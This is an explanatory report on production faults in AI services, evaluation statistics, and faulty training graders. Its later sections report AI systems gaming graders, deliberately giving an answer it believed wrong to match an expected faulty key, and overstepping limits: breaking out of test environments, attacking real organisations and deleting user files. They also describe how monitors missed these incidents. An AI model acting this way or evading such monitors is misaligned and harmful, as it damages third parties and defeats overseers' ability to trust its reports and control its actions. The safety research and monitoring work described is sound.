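On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic removed the setting on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

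The compiler bug affected how the program chose each token. Claude's serving code uses top-p sampling, usually with a limit of 0.99 or 0.999, so it has to rank tokens whose probabilities are spread over several chips. The bug developed as follows:

1. *Two levels of precision.* The model computed probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token dropped out of the draw. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds a highest probability of 0.4010 and another keeps only tokens that reach it. Because bfloat16 stores 0.4010 as about 0.4004, the most likely token falls below its own limit.
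2. *A workaround.* In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. They added code to prevent this.
3. *A repair.* In August 2025, they traced the disagreement to a compiler setting and rewrote the sampling code. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.
4. *A second bug.* The workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, an operation that quickly finds the k most likely tokens. It is supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely of these. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results and could omit the most likely token.
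5. *The fix.* Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to exact top-k, which no longer cost much extra time.

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "The capital of France is", a bug that omits that token forces the program to choose from the other 5%. The failure was intermittent, depending on which operations ran before and after and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

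Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word in the middle of a solution does not lower a benchmark score if the final answer is right. Complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation, and the company did not open an investigation until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two of the bugs as resolved on 9 September, then added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later.

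Failed requests are much easier to notice. On 16 June 2026, errors began at 17:23 UTC and reached about 10% of requests to the affected models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows a public notice at 17:29, six minutes later. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows a seven-minute delay before the notice in another outage that September.

### A forgetful programming tool

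In March and April 2026, users complained about Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

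A bug followed on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so the model can keep track of why it made particular edits. The service also caches recent prompts, which makes follow-up requests cheaper, but removes them after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when someone resumed a session after more than an hour, but the program also deleted it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which probably used up people's allowances faster.

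The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and use by staff had not revealed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

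Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

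Anthropic also tested whether automated review could have caught the deletion bug. When given the faulty code changes and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it covers a single bug in code that engineers already knew was faulty. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, and Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug.

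### Bugs and mistaken decisions

Three of these changes were specification errors rather than bugs, and the table lists them as mistaken decisions. It also includes a suggested check for each of the seven changes, though these checks are much easier to think of in hindsight.

| Change | Introduction to first fix | Kind | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–28 April 2025 | Mistaken decision | A test for sycophancy |
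| Misrouting | 5 August–4 September 2025 | Bug | Compare each prompt's length with the server type |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Bug | Count characters from unexpected scripts |
| Approximate top-k | 25 or 26 August–4 September 2025 | Bug | Require the most likely token to be among the candidates |
| Lower default effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Mistaken decision | Let some users try both settings |
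| Deleted reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Bug | Require reasoning to stay in the history between active turns |
| Length limits | 16–20 April 2026 | Mistaken decision | Run the broader evaluations before launch |

Four of the checks compare the program with a rule its designers already accepted, but they could still cause false alarms or miss a fault. For example, a check for unexpected Thai characters could flag a correct Thai translation, and adding a check to the sampling code might have changed how that code compiled and made the top-k bug disappear. The checks for mistaken decisions require someone to decide what a good answer is, or how long a user should wait for one.

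In July 2026, users also complained about the launch of ChatGPT Work, which combined ChatGPT with the programming tool Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports both poor design choices, such as making the most expensive computing settings too easy to select, and faults in plugins and existing multi-agent workflows.

More seriously, some users that month lost files when Codex deleted their home directories. 24tv.ua's Ukrainian news report *Будьте обрежені* relays OpenAI's explanation that the model tried to redirect the home directory variable to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real directory. This happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off automatic review. OpenAI called such cases very rare, but even a very low rate matters when the damage may be permanent.

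### Why small drops are hard to see

Anthropic did not publish the success rates behind the 3% drop, so assume that a model solves 80% of test items before a change and 77% afterwards. To compare two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items per version. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In this case, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900. With only 500 items per version, the chance of detecting the drop is about 21%.

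The tester can use fewer items by running the same ones on both versions. Suppose the old version alone solves 6% of the items and the new version alone solves 3%. The average score falls by 3 points, and about 800 items are enough to detect the drop, because the other 91% give the same result on both versions and add no noise to the comparison.

A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect. If misrouting lowered the success rate from an assumed 80% to an assumed 40% on the 0.8% of requests it affected, the average would fall by only 0.32 points, to 79.68%, and detecting the drop would take about 246,000 items per version. In the worst hour, when misrouting affected 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by 6.4 points, and about 680 items per version would have been enough.

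The fault is far easier to detect if the tester separates the results by server. The tester then compares a score of 80% on the correct servers with 40% on the wrong ones, which takes about 20 items from each group. If one live request in 125 reaches a wrong server, a random sample of 2,500 requests contains about 20 that did. Detecting the change in the overall average would take a sample about 100 times as large.

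However, dividing the data helps only if the fault is more common in some groups than in others. If misrouting is equally common in every country, dividing requests by country still leaves 0.8% affected in each. More groups also mean more false alarms, so each group needs a stricter limit. With 100 groups, lowering the false-alarm rate per group from 5% to 0.05% raises the required number of items from about 20 to 47.

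The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning affected only sessions resumed after more than an hour, so the useful division was by session type. An evaluation that runs every task without a pause that long can't reveal the bug, however many items it has.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how separating responses by user setting can help trace a fault. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits showed that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. After GPT-5.4, when the habit had become more obvious, another analysis compared responses by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as under the other settings. This helped OpenAI trace the habit to a reward used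 in training.

### Canary releases and tests on live systems

A *canary release* limits the damage from a bad change by giving it to a small share of traffic first. It usually works as follows:

1. The router sends, for example, 1% of requests to the new version.
2. A monitor compares errors, response times and, if possible, the quality of answers with those of the old version.
3. If no problem appears within a set time, the share grows in stages. Otherwise, all requests return to the old version.

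The old version supplies plenty of answers for comparison, so about 1,500 graded answers from the canary are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 77%. But a person or program still has to grade them.

Both companies had a safeguard of this kind before their 2025 incidents. OpenAI's A/B test measured approval, which flattery can increase. At Anthropic, the misrouting became much worse after a routine load-balancing change. The top-k bug depended on batch size, so a lightly used canary might not have triggered it. Some faults also take time to appear. An hour-long trial, for example, cannot include a session that someone resumes after more than an hour. In 2026, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less capable would have a gradual rollout and a *soak period*, during which the change stays at a limited scale for a while.

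Continuous evaluation on production systems can catch faults that did not come from a new model version. A program regularly sends tasks with known answers through the same router, harness and serving engine that users rely on. Anthropic promised such evaluations after the 2025 bugs, partly to catch errors in load balancing. However, if the test requests are distributed at random, only 0.8% of them will reach the wrong servers in a case like the 2025 routing bug. The program should therefore test every group of servers or record which group answered.

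When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI evaluated it on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines, which it then removed (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). The company also compared versions of the Codex program and tested two months of prompt changes, but found no decline from the prompts.

Response speed is easier to monitor automatically than answer quality because measuring it doesn't require judging the answers. OpenAI describes a system in which AI agents investigate alerts about slow responses. In just over three months, it tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600.

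### User reports and privacy

Users provide useful evidence of faults because they try real tasks under conditions that test designers may not expect. They also know what they wanted, so they can judge the output for many of their own requests. But the users who complain are not a random sample, and complaints can increase for reasons other than a fault.

The Codex investigation found a mixture of causes but no single large fault. Neither OpenAI's own use of the tool nor its main product metrics had shown an obvious problem. The company expanded the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it, and the team began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. One smaller bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer. Quality also fell when the program repeatedly summarised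 long conversations to make room for new text. Users had also begun to connect more tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations suggested that simpler setups worked better.

OpenAI's investigation apparently missed at least one bug. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault introduced in a release on 1 October 2025. Programs started by Codex could receive different environment settings from those in the user's command line. According to Fitch, the fault produced no obvious error message and occurred only in release builds with certain settings. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. This is Fitch's own account, but it illustrates how one user's detailed report can be more useful than many vague complaints.

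Privacy rules limit how far a company can investigate users' reports of faults. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025, these restrictions protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Some monitoring can work within this limit. A program could count cache misses or unexpected characters and show engineers only the totals for each server. Such counts might have revealed the deleted reasoning or the corrupted tokens, but a person or another model has to read an answer to judge whether its legal advice was sound.

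### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers who can't inspect a provider's servers can still test whether its model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a method that compares samples of text:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from a trusted reference. This can be a copy of the published model or the same service at an earlier date.
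2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the service under test.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token.
4. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times. If the original result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled results, the test concludes that the services differ.

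Suppose the reference answers are "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service's answers are "a red car" and "a red van". The two answers within each group match at two positions. Answers from different groups match at 1.25 positions on average, so the result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Two identical models would give zero on average, but four answers are far too few to rule out chance.

With about ten answers per prompt, a test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% against models that used reduced precision or added a hidden statistical watermark to their text. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They then tested, at a cost of less than $1 each, 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that were significantly different from those of the published models, though not necessarily worse.

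Later methods are cheap enough for frequent checks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over several requests. In tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, reported log probabilities.

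*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. The program finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. It later repeats the prompts and compares the results.

Low temperature makes such prompts very sensitive because the program divides the difference in token scores by the temperature before it calculates the probabilities. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small change raises one score by 0.01. That token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.001. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones that use only the output, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

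A sensitive test also detects harmless changes, such as a switch to another type of GPU, and can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, ten test requests have only an 8% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

A provider that secretly substitutes another model could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test that avoids recognisable patterns of requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method of Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers. At one, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different answers from the official models on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing such a test does not certify a service, because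 the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Providers could make outside checks easier by identifying exactly which version they serve. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine used dated or numbered identifiers, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one that had undergone safety evaluations. Six also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which could discourage independent testing.

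## Faulty rewards, faulty test environments and monitors that read behaviour (2025–2026)

When a wrong server setting makes a chatbot's answers worse, engineers can restore the old setting, because the model's weights have not changed. A fault in training is harder to undo. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in an *environment*, which supplies the instructions, files and tools. A *grader*, the code or model that scores each attempt, decides the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If the grader accepts wrong answers, the model can learn to produce them while the reward curve rises as it would in a healthy run. The curve could have risen in the same way in OpenAI's 2019 run with the reversed reward.

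Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a model collecting reward in a way its designers did not intend. The reward itself may be correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so training did not distinguish running right from looking for the coin, and the program learned to run right.

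### A test that rewards the wrong program

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with a deliberate weakness. The grader works out the expected answer from the same input that it has passed to the model's program, and the program can alter that input. As an invented example, suppose the task is to find the length of the shortest round trip through a list of towns. The grader works like this:

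1. It creates a list of 30 towns.
2. It runs the model's program on the list and stores the answer.
3. It runs a trusted program on the list to get the correct answer.
4. It gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not.

The model can pass by writing a program that deletes every town from the list and returns 0. The trusted program then receives an empty list. The shortest trip for an empty list also has length 0, so the answers match. Giving the model's program its own copy of the list would prevent this.

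Suppose that at first 99% of the model's attempts are honest and succeed 20% of the time, while the other 1% use the trick and always succeed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each round of training changes the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward, and that the honest attempts don't improve.

| Round | Attempts using the trick | Average reward | Problems really solved |
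|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 19.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.24 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.36 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.65 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 86% | 0.89 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.6% |

This looks like an excellent run on a reward chart, and checks on the computation would also pass. Real training moves in smaller steps, and honest attempts usually improve too, but the trick keeps its advantage as long as it succeeds more often than they do. Training can reinforce the trick only if some attempt finds it, so a weakness in a grader may do no harm for years and then cause harm when a more capable model trains on it.

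This example is a silent error because the programmer meant to use the original towns and the code did something else. If the programmer had tested every attempt on the same three lists, a model could have memorised the three answers. The code would then have worked as written, and the mistake would have been in the specification.

### How often graders are wrong

OpenAI has published two audits of public coding tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

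OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the task, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the task. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

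At least 16% of the tasks in the whole set, or about 82, are flawed. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so the audit was better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. A task with a test that accepts wrong solutions would rarely be chosen, because the model would appear to have solved it.

OpenAI also found that all the models it examined had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included details from the project's release notes about when that parameter had appeared. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an outside assessment by a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

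OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation as well. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, groups of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

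The engineers chose tests that accept incomplete fixes as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In a training environment, this flaw is more worrying than tests that reject good solutions, because it rewards the model for writing bad ones. Rejecting good solutions wastes effort and may teach the model to guess hidden names.

The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. At least 56 of those tasks were broken, even if the model solved all 531 that the agents did not count as broken. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes may still have been correct solutions, for instance where the model guessed a required name, but others probably were not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis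 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' change histories.

The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a lower figure from a separate audit of the full set, in which 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two counts are compatible because a solvable task can still have a test that accepts an incomplete fix. Both concern public benchmarks, so the share of faulty graders in the private environments where companies train their models could be quite different.

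### One model, three measurements

Faults in a grader matter more when the model looks for them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

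METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
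| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways of handling cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. METR considered none of the estimates robust, and noted that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

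### What a model learns from faulty environments

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether cheating on coding tasks has effects beyond producing bad solutions. They trained a model about the size of the company's Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. They regard this as a plausible picture of an ordinary training run at a company that put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

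The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the graders. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The starting model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests.

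The harmful behaviour appeared when there was a clear grader to satisfy. Without one, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage. They concluded that normal behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. The comparison is strong because the two versions differ only in the extra training, but the choice of environments makes it close to a worst case. It doesn't show how much harm a few undetected grader faults would do among thousands of sound environments.

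In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic reported that a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 it had trained to reward hack attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs. Eight other Claude models did not attack the company in any run.

The same assessment includes a rare account of faults in ordinary training. In some computer-use tasks, flaws in the environment made the intended solution unavailable. Claude Mythos 5 instead invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts, and reasoned that this was acceptable in a simulation. About 0.025% of its training episodes contained such behaviour.

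Milder cases were more common. A language model that read the training records flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training, because Mythos 5's reasoning recognised a rule and then justified not following it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the justification was that the tests would not check for compliance. In another 16%, Mythos 5 tried to guess the answer key. In one of these, it worked out the answer as 7 but gave 6 because it expected the key to be wrong. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic found no sign that its environments consistently encouraged such reasoning.

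Environments can also be built to discourage it, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for stopping. Anthropic used a few of these when it trained Mythos 5 but suspected that they made the model lazy, so it trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, though within the variation seen between earlier runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic dismissed the small decline as noise and released that version. It now considers the choice a mistake, since the decline was probably real.

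### Test environments with an open door

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests.

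The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a piece of secret text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, left the internet open. One model, Opus 4.7, could not find the text on its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model compromised a company's application and stopped after identifying the company as real.

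Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in two days. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. It involved a second configuration fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command did not work because of a mistake in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outside party's machine.

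The January incident therefore went undetected for about seven months, and the others for up to about four months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The incidents broke the rule that nothing inside the environment can reach the internet. This rule is a safety property that a program can check before a test begins, by trying every route to an outside address and refusing to start the test if one works. Anthropic listed this kind of validation and real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

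Such a check would not have helped in a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, because the configuration was as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but this time the testers had given it access on purpose.

Anthropic's own explanation changed in the same direction. In July, it described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 reacted mainly to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company's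 system in 69% of unaltered reruns and in 23% after the researchers added a notice forbidding access. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and, in two of the three cases, had read the evidence in a biased way.

### Monitors that read what a model does

Checks on the computation would also have missed the models' behaviour in these incidents. Finding the problem required reading a *transcript* (the record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results) and judging whether the behaviour was acceptable. People can do this for a few transcripts, but companies use other models to review millions of them.

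Some of these monitors read only the model's output, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Others also read the prompt, and some read only the actions and their results. A monitor may score this material with a small classifier trained on examples or with a general language model given written instructions on what to look for. In many systems, a fast filter first discards most of the material and a slower model then examines the rest.

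They also differ in when they act. An *offline* monitor reads transcripts afterwards and reports to people. A blocking monitor examines each action before it takes effect. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, works as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. If no existing permission covers the action, a classifier compares it with a set of rules.
3. If the action breaks a rule, the program denies it and shows the model the reason. The model can then try something else.
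4. After three denials in a row, the program asks the user what to do.

After the incidents, Anthropic added a stricter monitor for its own training and test runs. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's description quoted in a Reuters report by Dey. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation.

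The choice between blocking and offline monitoring depends on how quickly harm can occur. The incident runs took 10 to 34 hours each, so an offline monitor that read transcripts every hour could have stopped most of them partway through. But the malicious package was online for less than an hour before the site's security system removed it, and by then it had run on 15 machines.

### How much the monitors catch

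Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to several monitors that had not been running at the time. The table gives the share of the model's actions that each monitor would have denied or flagged.

| Incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | flagged only where the model described the harm itself |

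The share of actions denied differs from the chance of stopping the incident. If each denial were independent, an auto mode that denied 66% of actions would deny any given three in a row 29% of the time, so the user would soon hear about it. An auto mode that denied 7% would deny three in a row about once in 3,000 times. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

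The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, however. In the internal model's case, only the reasoning revealed the harm, and the monitor flagged none of the actions or results themselves. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and raising an alarm if either run flags something, would probably have caught all three incidents, but at about twice the cost and with more false alarms.

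Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them after the first incidents came to light, which makes the result less impressive. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would also have worked, since each flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in security tests because they flag too much. The assigned task in such tests already looks like an attack, so a monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

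Serious cases were rare in a larger search. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. If an engineer had received an alarm for every transcript selected in the first stage, fewer than one in a million alarms would have been for a case this severe. Having Claude read the transcripts makes the search practical, but any incident Claude misjudged would be missing from the count.

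Reading everything with a large model is also expensive, so companies have often sampled. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much internal traffic the company's offline monitors read at that time. One monitor, which saw only outputs, read all the reasoning from common agent programs. Another, which also saw the prompts, read 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other traffic involving tools. If calls are sampled independently at random, a monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful calls in a run at the higher rate, and a 2% chance at the lower one. Anthropic said in September that offline monitoring now covers nearly all internal use of agents.

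### Can a monitor trust what it reads?

These monitors are useful because they can catch faults for which nobody can write an exact rule. For example, no assertion in the code would fail when a model decides that the tests won't check something. Reading transcripts can also reveal the fault that caused the behaviour. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the environments where Mythos 5 behaved badly, mostly because of its regular monitoring of training. EleutherAI plans to test whether mixing a few problems that are very easy to cheat on into an evaluation can give early warning that a model has started to reward hack. This method might complement monitoring and would take less work, because it only requires counting how often the model cheats on these problems, without anyone or anything reading transcripts.

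Monitors that read behaviour can be unreliable because the evidence they receive may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down what influences them, and the Mythos 5 result shows that a plausible but wrong account can mislead a monitor even when it can see the model's actions. The monitor is also a trained model, with faults of its own that nobody can find by reading its code. When one Claude model judges another, the two may share a blind spot, just as a training run and its reference run can share a faulty compiler. Testing on known incidents cannot show how often this happens, because incidents that every monitor missed would not be among them.

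METR is more optimistic, and sees signs in GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. The model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had found relevant incidents through extensive internal monitoring and shared them. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought. If training punished suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave that reasoning out but keep misbehaving, and the monitor would lose its evidence.

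The same argument makes it hard to interpret a monitor that raises few alarms. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave. METR had already seen considerable reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Alarms could fall after a new round of training for either reason, and METR argues that outside testers cannot tell which before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR such access for Anthropic's own incidents, including permission for employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.
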